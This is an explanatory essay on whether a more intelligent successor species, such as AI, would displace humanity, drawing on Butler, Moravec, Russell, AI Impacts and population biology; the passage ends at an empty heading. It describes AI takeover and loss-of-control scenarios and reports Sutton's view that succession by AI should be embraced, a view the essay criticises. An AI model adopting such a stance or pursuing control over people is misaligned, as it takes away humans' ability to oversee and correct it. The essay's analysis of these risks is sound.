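# Would a More Intelligent Successor Species Inevitably Displace Humanity?

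## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The successor argument is that humans would die out if they came to share the Earth with more intelligent beings. These successors might be artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software emulations of human brains, or biologically enhanced humans. According to the argument, they would build a society in which ordinary humans could do no productive work, and ordinary humans would then dwindle to extinction, as a weaker species does when it competes with a stronger one. This could happen without anyone wishing humans harm, which separates the argument from two more familiar fears about AI, that it will deliberately kill people or suddenly seize power.

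Much of the reasoning comes from biology. In natural selection, a population changes because heritable variants reproduce at different rates, and in competitive exclusion, one species eliminates another that depends on the same limiting resource. The rest of the reasoning comes from economics and concerns what happens to wages when something cheaper can do the work, and to prices when someone richer wants the same land. Writers have made versions of the argument since 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

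### The argument step by step

Proponents seldom write the argument out in full, which makes its gaps easy to miss. In order, it has five steps.

1. A population more intelligent than present humans arises. Everything else depends on this step, and the questions that follow mostly grant it.
2. That population does all productive work better than people do. Whether this would leave human labour worthless is the matter of "If machines did every job better, would human work still earn a living?"
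3. Humans can no longer earn or hold resources. The same question tests the earning; "Could people who earn nothing from work survive?" tests the holding.
4. A population without resources shrinks, in the end to nothing. Here the argument leans on biology, so three questions bear on it: "Does natural selection work between species?", "When does a stronger competitor eliminate a weaker one?" and "What happened when species met, and did intelligence decide it?"
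5. Nothing stops the process. Successors might choose to support humans, or humans might keep enough power to insist on it. "Does competition among AI systems select for indifference to humans?" (the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that it would) and "Could humans last alongside a more capable population?" deal with those two possibilities, and "Is displacement inevitable?" with the chain as a whole.

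Step 3 claims both that people will have no work and that they will have no food, but the first could be true without the second. A person may earn nothing and still own land, shares or a right to a pension, and most retired people in rich countries live roughly this way. Anyone who argues that losing work leads to losing food therefore has to explain how people lose what they own as well as what they earn.

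A chain like this is also less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the figure is about 33 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative, and the calculation covers only this route, though humanity could reach the same end by another. Still, a person could find every step plausible and be wrong to call the conclusion certain.

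"Possible", "likely" and "inevitable" are three different claims. Displacement is possible if it happens on at least one realistic course of events, likely if the courses on which it happens are together more probable than the rest, and inevitable only if it happens on every course open to people. A single credible way out refutes the claim that displacement is inevitable, but not the claim that it is likely. Many writers also attach a condition, such as a completely free market or machines of a certain design, and dropping it makes the claim much stronger than the one they made. Predicting that humans will eventually disappear is also different from predicting displacement, because almost every species that ever lived is extinct, and humans may well die out with no successor involved.

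### What people would lose

"Displacement" can mean four different losses. People can lose their jobs, in the sense that nobody will pay a living wage for anything they do. They can lose their share of the world's income and resources. They can lose control, which is the power to decide what happens, including to themselves. And their population can shrink, in the extreme case to zero.

A population can suffer some of these without the others, although the argument treats them as stages of a single process. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans ended up with 1 per cent of it, their share would have collapsed, but they would still be ten times richer than before. Population can also fall without any competitor, because couples have fewer than two children.

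"Humanity" may keep control even if most humans do not. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but found some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and described two possible outcomes. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People lose control without machines seizing it or anyone handing it over. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the large systems, and most people are at its mercy because their work is no longer needed. The elite may support them, reduce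 their numbers by lowering the birth rate, or kill them.

### Butler's horses and dogs

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made an early version of the claim in a letter signed "Cellarius", which The Press printed as *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863. Butler proposed, with mock solemnity, that machines formed a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, descended from the lever and already as elaborate as the steamship *Great Eastern*. He argued that people were themselves building the creature that would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth". Each year they gave machines more power and more capacity for self-regulation, which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Butler concluded that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time".

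Butler thought humans would survive but become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off domesticated than wild. He considered the two races' interests inseparable because they depended on each other. Machines needed people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. In terms of the four losses, Butler's humans lose control but keep their numbers. They also keep their jobs, since tending machines takes up more and more of their lives.

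Butler noticed that this reassurance holds only until machines can reproduce without people. He thought that day was very remote, but he conceded that machines already helped to make machines and that people had an interest in taking the process further. Without that dependence, his case for kind treatment rests only on the analogy with livestock. The analogy is a poor guarantee, given that he believed eating meat had on balance added to the happiness of animals.

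Butler wrote in the letter that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. This is domesticated selection, in which a breeder, developer or owner controls what reproduces, as opposed to blind selection, in which no one with foresight chooses. Butler saw that breeders could end up serving what they breed. He ended by advising people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, their servitude had already begun.

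### Moravec's marsupials

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the version with extinction in it. The key passage comes from his book *Robot* (1999), which Joy quotes at length. It begins with a general rule, that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", and with a case. South America was once an island continent populated by marsupials, mammals that carry their young in pouches. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined it to North America, placental mammals came south. They had slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, and by Moravec's account they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. (The fossil record is less tidy, as the section on encounters between species explains.)

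Moravec then wrote that in a completely free marketplace, superior robots would "surely" affect humans as the placentals affected the marsupials. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond human reach. Unable to pay for the necessities of life, biological humans would disappear.

The two halves of the passage describe different mechanisms. In Moravec's account, placentals and marsupials were rivals, whereas the robots in his market compete mainly with each other and harm humans by driving up the prices of matter, energy and space. But rising prices ruin only those who have to buy, and they enrich anyone who owns these resources, so the argument works only if humans have little to sell. If "superior" in Moravec's rule about species just means "the one that won", the rule is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it means more intelligent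 or more capable, the rule needs evidence, because capability is not the same as fitness, the expected rate of reproduction in a given environment.

Moravec qualified this argument in the next lines. He wrote that there was probably "some breathing room" because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and he thought taxes on robot labour could support human populations in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

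Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected robots to displace human labour so broadly that the average working day would have to fall almost to zero to keep everyone usefully employed. He described two ways to give people an income without work. Since owners still receive dividends when machines replace staff, one was to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries, an idea he credited to James Albus of the National Bureau of Standards. The other was to tax the robot companies and pay the proceeds out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Only humans would vote, and lawmakers would build the law into the robot corporations' motives.

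Moravec was less comforting about the long run. In the essay, unrestricted superintelligence is confined to space, where companies no longer tied to Earth, and humans who have given up their legal humanity, redesign themselves without limit. Competition is fiercer and development faster there, and stronger entities routinely absorb those that fall behind. Humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" before joining in may be absorbed too. Joy therefore had grounds for reading Moravec as expecting extinction, although the marsupial passage alone supports that conclusion only for a completely free market, and only as long as nobody intervenes.

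### The gorilla problem and the second species

More recent versions mostly leave out the economics and argue directly from intelligence to control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the best-known version the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that Scott Emmons quotes, Russell writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. Whether gorillas survive now depends largely on human decisions. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

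Gorillas still exist, so they are a poor example for proving extinction. They have lost control, which is what Russell asks about. He treats jobs separately. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, he calls it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine work more cheaply, pushing wages below the poverty line for people who cannot compete for the remaining skilled jobs.

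Russell's language about control is stronger, but conditional. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he recalls that Alan Turing told a Manchester audience in 1951 to expect machines "to take control" at some stage. Russell considers this "almost inevitable" under what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot specify what they want completely and correctly, so a sufficiently capable machine will pursue something slightly different and prevail over them. He proposes another design, in which the machine remains uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them. He has since grown more worried about the time available, but Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (2026), quotes him as saying that humans could perhaps "coexist indefinitely" with such systems if designers built in safety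 from the beginning.

The research group AI Impacts sets out the wider family of analogies as premises in its *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk). The first premise is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. For example, when people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it. On this argument, if another "species" with greater abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value. Another premise is that AI will be that species. The argument does not involve work, wages, food or a fall in human numbers.

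AI Impacts also lists objections to the first premise. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. "Cognitive abilities" is a loose term, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no power over people. And human dominance may owe more to culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on, than to the intelligence of any individual. These are serious objections to the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but they are weaker against the modest version that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives in a passage quoted on the same page. He likes the analogy as a two-sentence explanation of why AI might be dangerous, but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

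Two other quotations collected there show how much the wording matters. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful species if AI systems do not want to obey, so the outcome depends on what those systems want. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have. This is close to competitive exclusion, but Altman's example was being the dominant species, and a species can lose dominance and still survive.

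### Expecting succession and welcoming it

Some people, such as Moravec, accept the second-species argument's forecast but reject the value judgement it ends with. A 1999 review of *Robot* in *The Futurist* reported that he did not lament the prospect of machines surpassing people and saw them as "children of our minds", heirs who would share human goals and values. If that description is right, humanity's fate looks more like one generation giving way to another than like the end of the marsupials, though the forecast for biological humans is the same.

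Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), holds both views and usually states them separately. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is "inevitable", and acknowledged that the results could be good or bad. He then encouraged people to think positively about succession, as a success for science and a great transition in the history of the universe. He thought people could choose whether to regard the successors as humanity's offspring or as strangers.

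The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* combines the two views. Sutton writes that AI can be seen as a further great stage in the universe's history, and an inevitable one, "in which case it should be embraced". That conclusion does not follow, since death is also inevitable and few people conclude that they should embrace it early. Nor does an outcome being terrible mean that it won't happen. Butler called for war on the machines while insisting that their supremacy was only a matter of time.

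Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps and the conclusion, but he did not share Sutton's optimism. Kinship with the successors would not be enough to reassure him. If people learned that the next human generation would be Nazis, he said, they would worry about handing power to them. He wanted to give AI systems good values in advance, as parents try to do with children, to influence which kind of succession takes place.

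## Does natural selection work between species?

Step 4 of the successor argument, in which a population without resources shrinks to nothing, owes much of its persuasiveness to the idea that natural selection removes the less fit. Biologists have good evidence that selection removes less fit variants within a species. The idea is harder to apply to whole species, and biologists have argued for half a century about what that would mean.

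### Lewontin's conditions

Many modern definitions of natural selection go back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

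While these hold, the population evolves. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so genes are only one possibility.

His heredity condition was stricter than it needed to be. Offspring have to inherit the trait, but not the reproductive advantage it gave their parents. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and children take after their parents in height. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction.

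The conditions describe change within one population. Suppose an island has green and brown beetles of the same species, and birds find the green ones more easily. The brown beetles therefore leave more offspring, most of them brown, and after many generations nearly every beetle is brown. The trait has spread by inheritance through a population whose members share ancestors and descendants.

Now suppose a larger species of beetle reaches the island and eats the food that the small species needs, until the small species dies out. The island's beetles are larger than before, but no trait has spread by inheritance through a shared population. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion and describe it with different equations, which "When does a stronger competitor eliminate a weaker one?" explains.

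Lewontin's 1980 restatement of his conditions refers to variation "among members of a species", which covers the brown beetles but not the large ones. The distinction matters because the evidence for natural selection within species is overwhelming, and people who describe displacement as natural selection draw confidence from that evidence. The exclusion of one species by another has its own conditions, and anyone who predicts it has to show that they hold.

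Godfrey-Smith describes a borderline case he calls culling, in which a population contains two types, one of which fights off disease less well and dies faster, and nobody reproduces during the period. The proportions of the two types change, although nobody has inherited anything. He thinks it is largely right to say that culling is only one part of natural selection and doesn't count as natural selection by itself. If humans died out alongside machines that never copied themselves, that would also be culling.

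### A falling share and a falling number

In 1970 George Price, an American who had taken up population genetics in London, published an equation for the change in a population's average value of a trait. It has one term for selection and another for transmission, which covers offspring that differ from their parents. Without the transmission term it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one period. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of descendants it has at the end of the period, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and negative if they tend to have lower fitness.

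In a hypothetical population of 90 humans and 10 machines, the number of humans stays constant and the number of machines grows by 10 per cent a period. The trait z is 1 for a human and 0 for a machine, so its average, z̄, is the human share, which starts at 0.9. The transmission term is zero because humans only have humans and machines only make machines. Each human leaves 1 individual on average and each machine leaves 1.1, so average fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.01. The covariance of fitness, w, and z is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages, or 0.9 − 1.01 × 0.9 = −0.009. Dividing by 1.01 gives the change in the human share, −0.0089.

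The human share therefore falls by 0.0089 in the first period, from 90 per cent to about 89.1 per cent (90 humans out of 101 individuals). Machines outnumber humans from the 24th period. After 50 periods there are about 1,174 machines and still 90 humans, who make up about 7 per cent of the total.

The equation gives the same result if the number of machines stays at 10 and the number of humans shrinks by a factor of 1.1 each period, because the ratio of human to machine fitness is the same as before. The human share again falls by 0.0089 in the first period and to about 7 per cent after 50 periods, but by then less than one human remains. The human share can fall without the number of humans falling, so the equation alone is not enough to distinguish these two histories.

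Lewontin criticised fellow geneticists for a version of this mistake, which was to confuse relative fitness with absolute rates of reproduction. He also pointed out that selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one strain doubles every day and the other every two days. After ten days the slower strain makes up only 3 per cent of the bacteria, but it has grown to 32 times its starting number.

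This growth can't continue once the broth runs out. Lewontin considered populations whose total size depends on a fixed resource such as space, where one type can gain only if another loses. If the Earth had room for only 100 humans and machines together, a 7 per cent share would mean seven humans. The successor argument therefore depends on both populations using the same limited resource, and rapid copying by machines doesn't create that competition until the machines have multiplied enough to reach the limit.

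### Progress, intelligence and the good of the species

Even where natural selection clearly operates, it doesn't necessarily favour intelligence. Fitness depends on the environment, and Lewontin's conditions for selection don't include intelligence. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that many early predictions about evolving machines relied on an outdated picture in which selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence, which made machines look like the obvious next stage.

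Some trends in the history of life look like progress. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2017) explains how some of these can arise even if the trait gives no advantage. If a group starts close to a lower limit, such as the smallest size at which a mammal can live, random changes have more room to go up than down. The largest species get larger and the average rises, even if large animals do no better than small ones. Jablonski calls this a passive trend and considers it the best explanation for the rise in average mammal size. The most common size among mammals today is only about 100 grams.

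Intelligence has a lower limit too, so a rise in the intelligence of the cleverest animals is weak evidence that selection generally favors intelligence. Intelligence may still have given human ancestors a large advantage in their own circumstances. Under the passive explanation, the fact that the most intelligent species today is more intelligent than any before it just doesn't show that selection produces ever more intelligent species.

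The myxoma virus in Australia shows how far capability and fitness can diverge. Lewontin describes how the authorities introduced it to control rabbits, and how at first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Later it killed a smaller proportion, partly because the rabbits had become more resistant and partly because the virus had become milder, as tests on laboratory rabbits confirmed. Mosquitoes carry myxoma between rabbits and do not bite dead ones, so strains that killed quickly had less time to spread, and milder strains became more common.

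Selection does not work for the good of the species either. Lewontin compares this to a run on a bank, where each depositor does best by withdrawing first, although everyone loses if everyone does it. Similarly, selection can spread faster feeding among plant-eating animals even if the faster feeders waste food, and in an extreme case the population would use up its food and die out. In house mice, a gene variant called t spreads because it gets into about 85 per cent of the sperm of males that carry one copy. But males with two copies are sterile, so small groups in which every male has two copies die out.

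Gains in the fitness of individuals can drive their species to extinction. Jablonski lists several names that biologists use for this, including "evolutionary suicide." A successor population could also go extinct this way, since reproducing faster than humans would not keep it from exhausting the resources it lives on.

### Selection among species

Some biologists, including Lewontin, have applied selection to whole species. His conditions for natural selection also make sense for species, since species differ, some last longer or split into new species more often, and daughter species resemble their parent species. He wrote that natural selection at this level "obviously must occur", citing rats and house mice. They happened to suit the farms and buildings that people made, and their numbers exploded, while wild relatives that could not leave their old habitats disappeared or nearly did.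 But he also complained that biologists widely accepted selection above the level of the individual on very little direct evidence.

Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, go further and treat species as Darwinian individuals, which selection can act on just as it acts on organisms. If they are right, it makes sense to say that selection can favour one species over another, but we still need to know what it takes to show that it has.

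In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), the palaeontologists Vrba and Gould separated two ideas that biologists had treated as one. Sorting means that some entities are born and die at different rates from others. Selection is one possible cause of sorting. Species can also come and go at different rates because of selection among the organisms within them, or by chance. Lieberman and Vrba (2005), in *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection*, trace how Gould began with a more descriptive definition of species selection and later distinguished it from sorting.

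If machines existed in a thousand years and humans did not, that would be sorting. To call it selection, we would need evidence that some difference between humans and machines caused the outcome. A pandemic that killed humans and spared machines would arguably count as selection, because susceptibility to infection is such a difference, but it would have nothing to do with intelligence or competition.

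Jablonski also distinguishes between traits of species and traits of organisms. Species selection in the strict sense depends on traits that belong to the species as a whole, and his main example is geographic range, the area where a species lives. Range varies between species, widespread species survive longer, and related species have more similar ranges than chance would produce, so range meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Among clams and other bivalves on the two coasts of North America, a species' range in the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, helps to predict whether it survived. If the trait belongs to organisms, as body size does, Jablonski calls the result effect macroevolution. An effect of individual intelligence on extinction would be an example.

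The measure of success also changes. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines two kinds of multilevel selection. A group's fitness can mean the number of organisms its members produce or the number of new groups it gives rise to. Jablonski says that evolution above the species level mainly involves the second. By that count, the growth from 10 machines to 1,174 in the earlier example would make no difference, because there was still one machine population and one human population at the end.

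Species selection supports the successor argument less than it first appears to. Biologists detect it as a statistical tendency across many species over millions of years, and Jablonski points out that chance plays a larger part when there are few species. Humans would meet a successor population only once. A general tendency for some kinds of species to last longer would bear on the odds of that encounter, but it could not make the outcome inevitable. The trait with the best evidence for helping species last is a wide geographic range, which humans have, since they live on every continent.

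### Are AI systems descendants?

Supporters of generalised Darwinism also extend selection beyond biology. They hold that Lewontin's conditions describe a process that can occur in any medium, including languages, firms and software. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin already thought natural selection could apply to languages. The section "Does competition among AI systems select for indifference to humans?" covers whether selection will shape AI systems that compete with one another.

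In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson uses the general theory to reach a reassuring conclusion about humans and AI. He argues that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even different ones. Hanson counts future AIs as literal descendants, because in the general theory a thing's descendants are any similar things that it causes to exist later and that tend to produce descendants in turn. DNA is only one way to do this. He says that human evolution has run mostly on culture for hundreds of thousands of years, and that AI systems are now inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can.

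By this definition, many things are descendants. Hanson accepts that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles technically qualify. They are poor descendants because they share few features with the person and soon stop moving. A novel that influences other novelists is a better descendant, as is a computer virus that can alter its own copies. Since nearly anything can qualify, Hanson's argument depends mostly on which descendants most deserve indulgence. These are the ones that inherit more features, most need support, do least harm to other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce widely in many circumstances.

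AI systems that displaced humans would do badly on one of those tests, because human children are descendants too. Descendants can also be rivals. In many animal species, grown offspring compete with their parents for food and territory. The successor argument depends on humans and their successors living at the same time and wanting the same things, whether or not humans made the successors.

Two objections in the readers' comments on Hanson's post also seem right. One is that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring. The other is that people care about particular human beings, and about humanity for what humans have in common, but seldom about descendants as such. Hanson can reasonably answer the first by saying that he is using a wider theory. The second is harder to answer, because a theory of what tends to spread doesn't give anyone a reason to want those things to spread.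 Patel's worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis illustrates this, since they would be descendants in every sense.

A more technical difficulty is that AI systems don't fit neatly into a family tree. In standard cases of Darwinian evolution, as Boudry and Friederich describe them, individuals inherit from a small number of parents, and the lines of descent branch without rejoining. Culture also passes sideways, for example when companies borrow ideas from competitors, and AI developers share improvements across different lines of systems. The more this happens, the more tangled the lines become and the less natural selection explains. An AI system trained on the writing of millions of people has no parents in the ordinary sense.

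### When humans and machines would form one population

If humans and machines belonged to a single population, Lewontin's conditions would apply to them directly, with "human" and "machine" as two variants. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats competition over reproduction as a central feature of such populations. In the clearest cases, when one member leaves more offspring, others leave fewer. Individuals scattered over separate planets would still have births, deaths and inherited differences, but what happened to one would not affect the rest.

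By this standard, the 90 humans and 10 machines barely form a population, because the machines multiply without affecting the humans. The same is true of Lewontin's two strains in unlimited broth, although he counts them as a case of selection. Godfrey-Smith's framework allows for degrees, so one can call such cases marginal. Humans and machines would become more like a single population if each additional machine made it harder for people to raise children, for instance by taking farmland or electricity that families needed. Machines that ran entirely on sunlight in deep space would not be part of that population.

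Ants and mice that eat the same seeds compete and limit each other's numbers, but few biologists would call them one population. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* agrees that reproductive competition is a core attribute of a population but argues that it is not enough. It adds the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability, which is roughly that members of a group can exchange genes or take one another's place in the environment. A machine can replace a person in a factory but not as a parent of humans, and it needs chips and power where a person needs food and clean water. Emulated human minds might be more exchangeable with one another than with anyone who has a body.

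Stegenga, in *Population Pluralism and Natural Selection*, rejects the search for a single test of what counts as a population. He argues that individuals can be related in many different ways that let them evolve together, and that stricter definitions run into counterexamples. A pluralist could therefore treat humans and machines as one population for some purposes and as two for others. This barely weakens the case against the successor argument. If humans and machines are one population, it is correct to describe a fall in the human share as selection against humans, but as the arithmetic showed, the number of humans may not fall at all.

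### Enhanced humans

Biologically enhanced humans are the only kind of successor to which natural selection applies in its ordinary sense. They would be born to human parents and could have children with ordinary people, at least at first. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined a future America divided between the "GenRich", who carry added genes, and the "Naturals", who do not. He supposed that the two classes would mix less and less and eventually become separate species, unable to interbreed.

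In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi responded to that prospect by proposing an international treaty to ban reproductive cloning and genetic changes that children would inherit. They feared that a new species might regard ordinary humans as inferior and enslave or kill them, or that ordinary humans might strike first. Their fear of deliberate violence doesn't depend on one species outcompeting the other. Silver's class division is closer to displacement, but it would require the two groups to hardly ever have children together for many generations.

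As long as enhanced and unenhanced people have children together, traits spread if they go with having more surviving children. Suppose 10 per cent of people are enhanced, the two groups do not mix, and enhanced couples average 1.5 children while other couples average 2. The enhanced share falls to 7.7 per cent in one generation and below 3 per cent in five, however clever or rich the enhanced people are. With mixing, the added genes would spread into other families but would still become rarer if carriers had fewer children.

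This calculation leaves out the transmission term, which could matter a great deal here because parents without the enhancement might buy it for their children. If 5 per cent of children born to ordinary couples in that first generation were enhanced, the enhanced share would rise from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent despite the lower birth rate. The trait would then be spreading through parents' choices, so it could become universal without any family line ending, and its future would depend on prices, laws and fashion as much as on fertility.

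Recent selection in Iceland appears to have acted against a trait related to intelligence, the genetic tendency towards longer education. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues measured this tendency with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Icelanders with higher scores had children later and had fewer of them. Across 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard units per decade. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimated that the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

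The economist Jonathan Beauchamp also found selection against education in the United States. In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), he studied people of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 and estimated that selection was reducing education by about 1.5 months per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more than that over the same era because societies changed much faster than genes did.

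Both studies measured variants linked to education, which is not the same as intelligence. Some of those variants may act through patience, health or ambition, and much of the link with family size may arise because long schooling delays parenthood. Beauchamp also warned against projecting his result beyond one generation. The effects are small. At the measured Icelandic rate, the average score would take about a thousand years to fall by one standard unit. But in two rich countries where education generally raises earnings, the variants linked to more schooling have been getting slightly rarer, which is the opposite of what the successor argument would lead people to expect.

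## When does a stronger competitor eliminate a weaker one?

Step 4 of the successor argument requires a process that reduces a population to zero, and competitive exclusion is one. Biologists have observed it in test tubes, but they have also seen similar competitors coexist in the same kind of tube, and they know a good deal about what determines the outcome.

### Gause's test tubes

In the early 1930s Georgy Gause, a biologist in Moscow, tested whether two species could live indefinitely on one steady supply of food. *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes his experiments with *Paramecium*, single-celled creatures that eat bacteria. He put 20 *Paramecium caudatum* and 20 of the smaller *Paramecium aurelia* into a tube with five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria. Other tubes held one species alone. Every day he spun the tubes so that the cells sank,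 replaced the liquid and added the same dose of bacteria. He also removed, counted and destroyed a tenth of each population every day.

Each species multiplied and then levelled off when grown alone. When they were grown together, both multiplied for about a week, until they were using all the food. After that, *P. aurelia* kept increasing and *P. caudatum* dwindled. Gause reported that under these conditions one species always displaced the other completely.

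Gause then repeated the experiment in a better-controlled liquid. The same ration of bacteria supported 105 units of *P. aurelia* by volume but only 64 of *P. caudatum*, and *P. aurelia* also multiplied faster. By the fifth day, the two species had taken up all the food. From then on, each time he removed a tenth of both populations, *P. aurelia* replaced its losses sooner and took some of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating.

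The winner, *P. aurelia*, had about two-fifths the volume of *P. caudatum*. Its advantage depended on the food Gause used, a bacterium whose waste held *P. caudatum* back. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster and *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so either could win depending on which trait mattered more.

Gause published the case of coexistence in a 1935 follow-up. *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) describes how he paired *P. aurelia* with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, on a mixed diet. *P. aurelia* made better use of bacteria floating in the upper liquid, and *P. bursaria* made better use of yeast that had sunk to the bottom. Either species could live anywhere in the tube, but both persisted, and within limits the mixture returned to the same balance after a disturbance. Gause concluded that one species completely expels another only when both occupy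 the same niche, meaning the resources and conditions a population depends on and the population's effect on them.

Macmillan's textbook account, *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, gives the same explanation for why *P. caudatum* died out alongside *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*. Food may not be the only factor, though. According to *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its body and may release chemicals that affect its competitors.

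### The competition equations

Gause was testing equations that the American Alfred Lotka and the Italian Vito Volterra had worked out in the 1920s. Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *gauseR*, count his experiments among the earliest and clearest tests of their models. For a population of H humans and M machines, the equations are:

dH/dt = r₁H × (K₁ − H − aM) ÷ K₁

dM/dt = r₂M × (K₂ − M − bH) ÷ K₂

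The left-hand sides, dH/dt and dM/dt, are the rates at which the human and machine populations change. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ are how fast each population would grow, per head, with unlimited room. K₁ is the human carrying capacity, the number of humans the environment would support if there were no machines, and K₂ is the number of machines it would support if there were no humans. The coefficient a is the effect of one more machine on human growth, relative to the effect of one more human. If a is 0.1, ten more machines slow human growth as much as one more human does. The coefficient b is the effect of one more human on machine growth, relative to the effect of one more machine.

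A full population of machines therefore takes up a × K₂ human places, and a full population of humans takes up b × K₁ machine places. The outcome depends on whether those places are enough to fill the other side's capacity:

- Both populations persist if aK₂ is less than K₁ and bK₁ is less than K₂.
- Machines eliminate humans if aK₂ is at least K₁ and bK₁ is less than K₂.
- Humans eliminate machines if bK₁ is at least K₂ and aK₂ is less than K₁.
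- If aK₂ is greater than K₁ and bK₁ is greater than K₂, the population with a big enough head start eliminates the other.

Suppose the carrying capacities are 1,000 for humans and 5,000 for machines, and a and b are both 0.1. A full population of machines takes up 500 human places out of 1,000, and a full population of humans takes up 100 machine places out of 5,000, so both persist. They stop changing when both brackets equal zero, which gives:

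H = (K₁ − aK₂) ÷ (1 − ab) = 500 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 505

M = (K₂ − bK₁) ÷ (1 − ab) = 4,900 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 4,949

Ecologists would call this stable coexistence, even though almost half the humans are gone. A proof that two populations can coexist rules out extinction, but it doesn't show how many people are left or how they live.

The human population is also very sensitive to a. If a rises to 0.15 and nothing else changes, 254 humans remain. At 0.19 there are 51, and at 0.2 there are none. The number of machines rises only slightly, from 4,949 to 5,000.

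Humans also vanish if a stays at 0.1 and the machines' carrying capacity doubles to 10,000. A small effect per machine therefore does not protect humans by itself, because better technology could let the same planet support many more machines.

Growth rates do not appear in any of the four conditions. Machines that copy themselves in an hour would reach the same final balance as machines that take a year, only sooner. Growth rates do matter if something keeps removing members of both populations, as Gause did every day. By his estimates of how much each species ate, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* were so evenly matched that neither would win under the equations without removal. He thought *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* mainly because it multiplied faster and so replaced its losses faster. Wars or disasters that destroyed equal shares of humans and machines would favour machines in the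 same way, because people need about twenty years to raise an adult.

### Overlap and advantage

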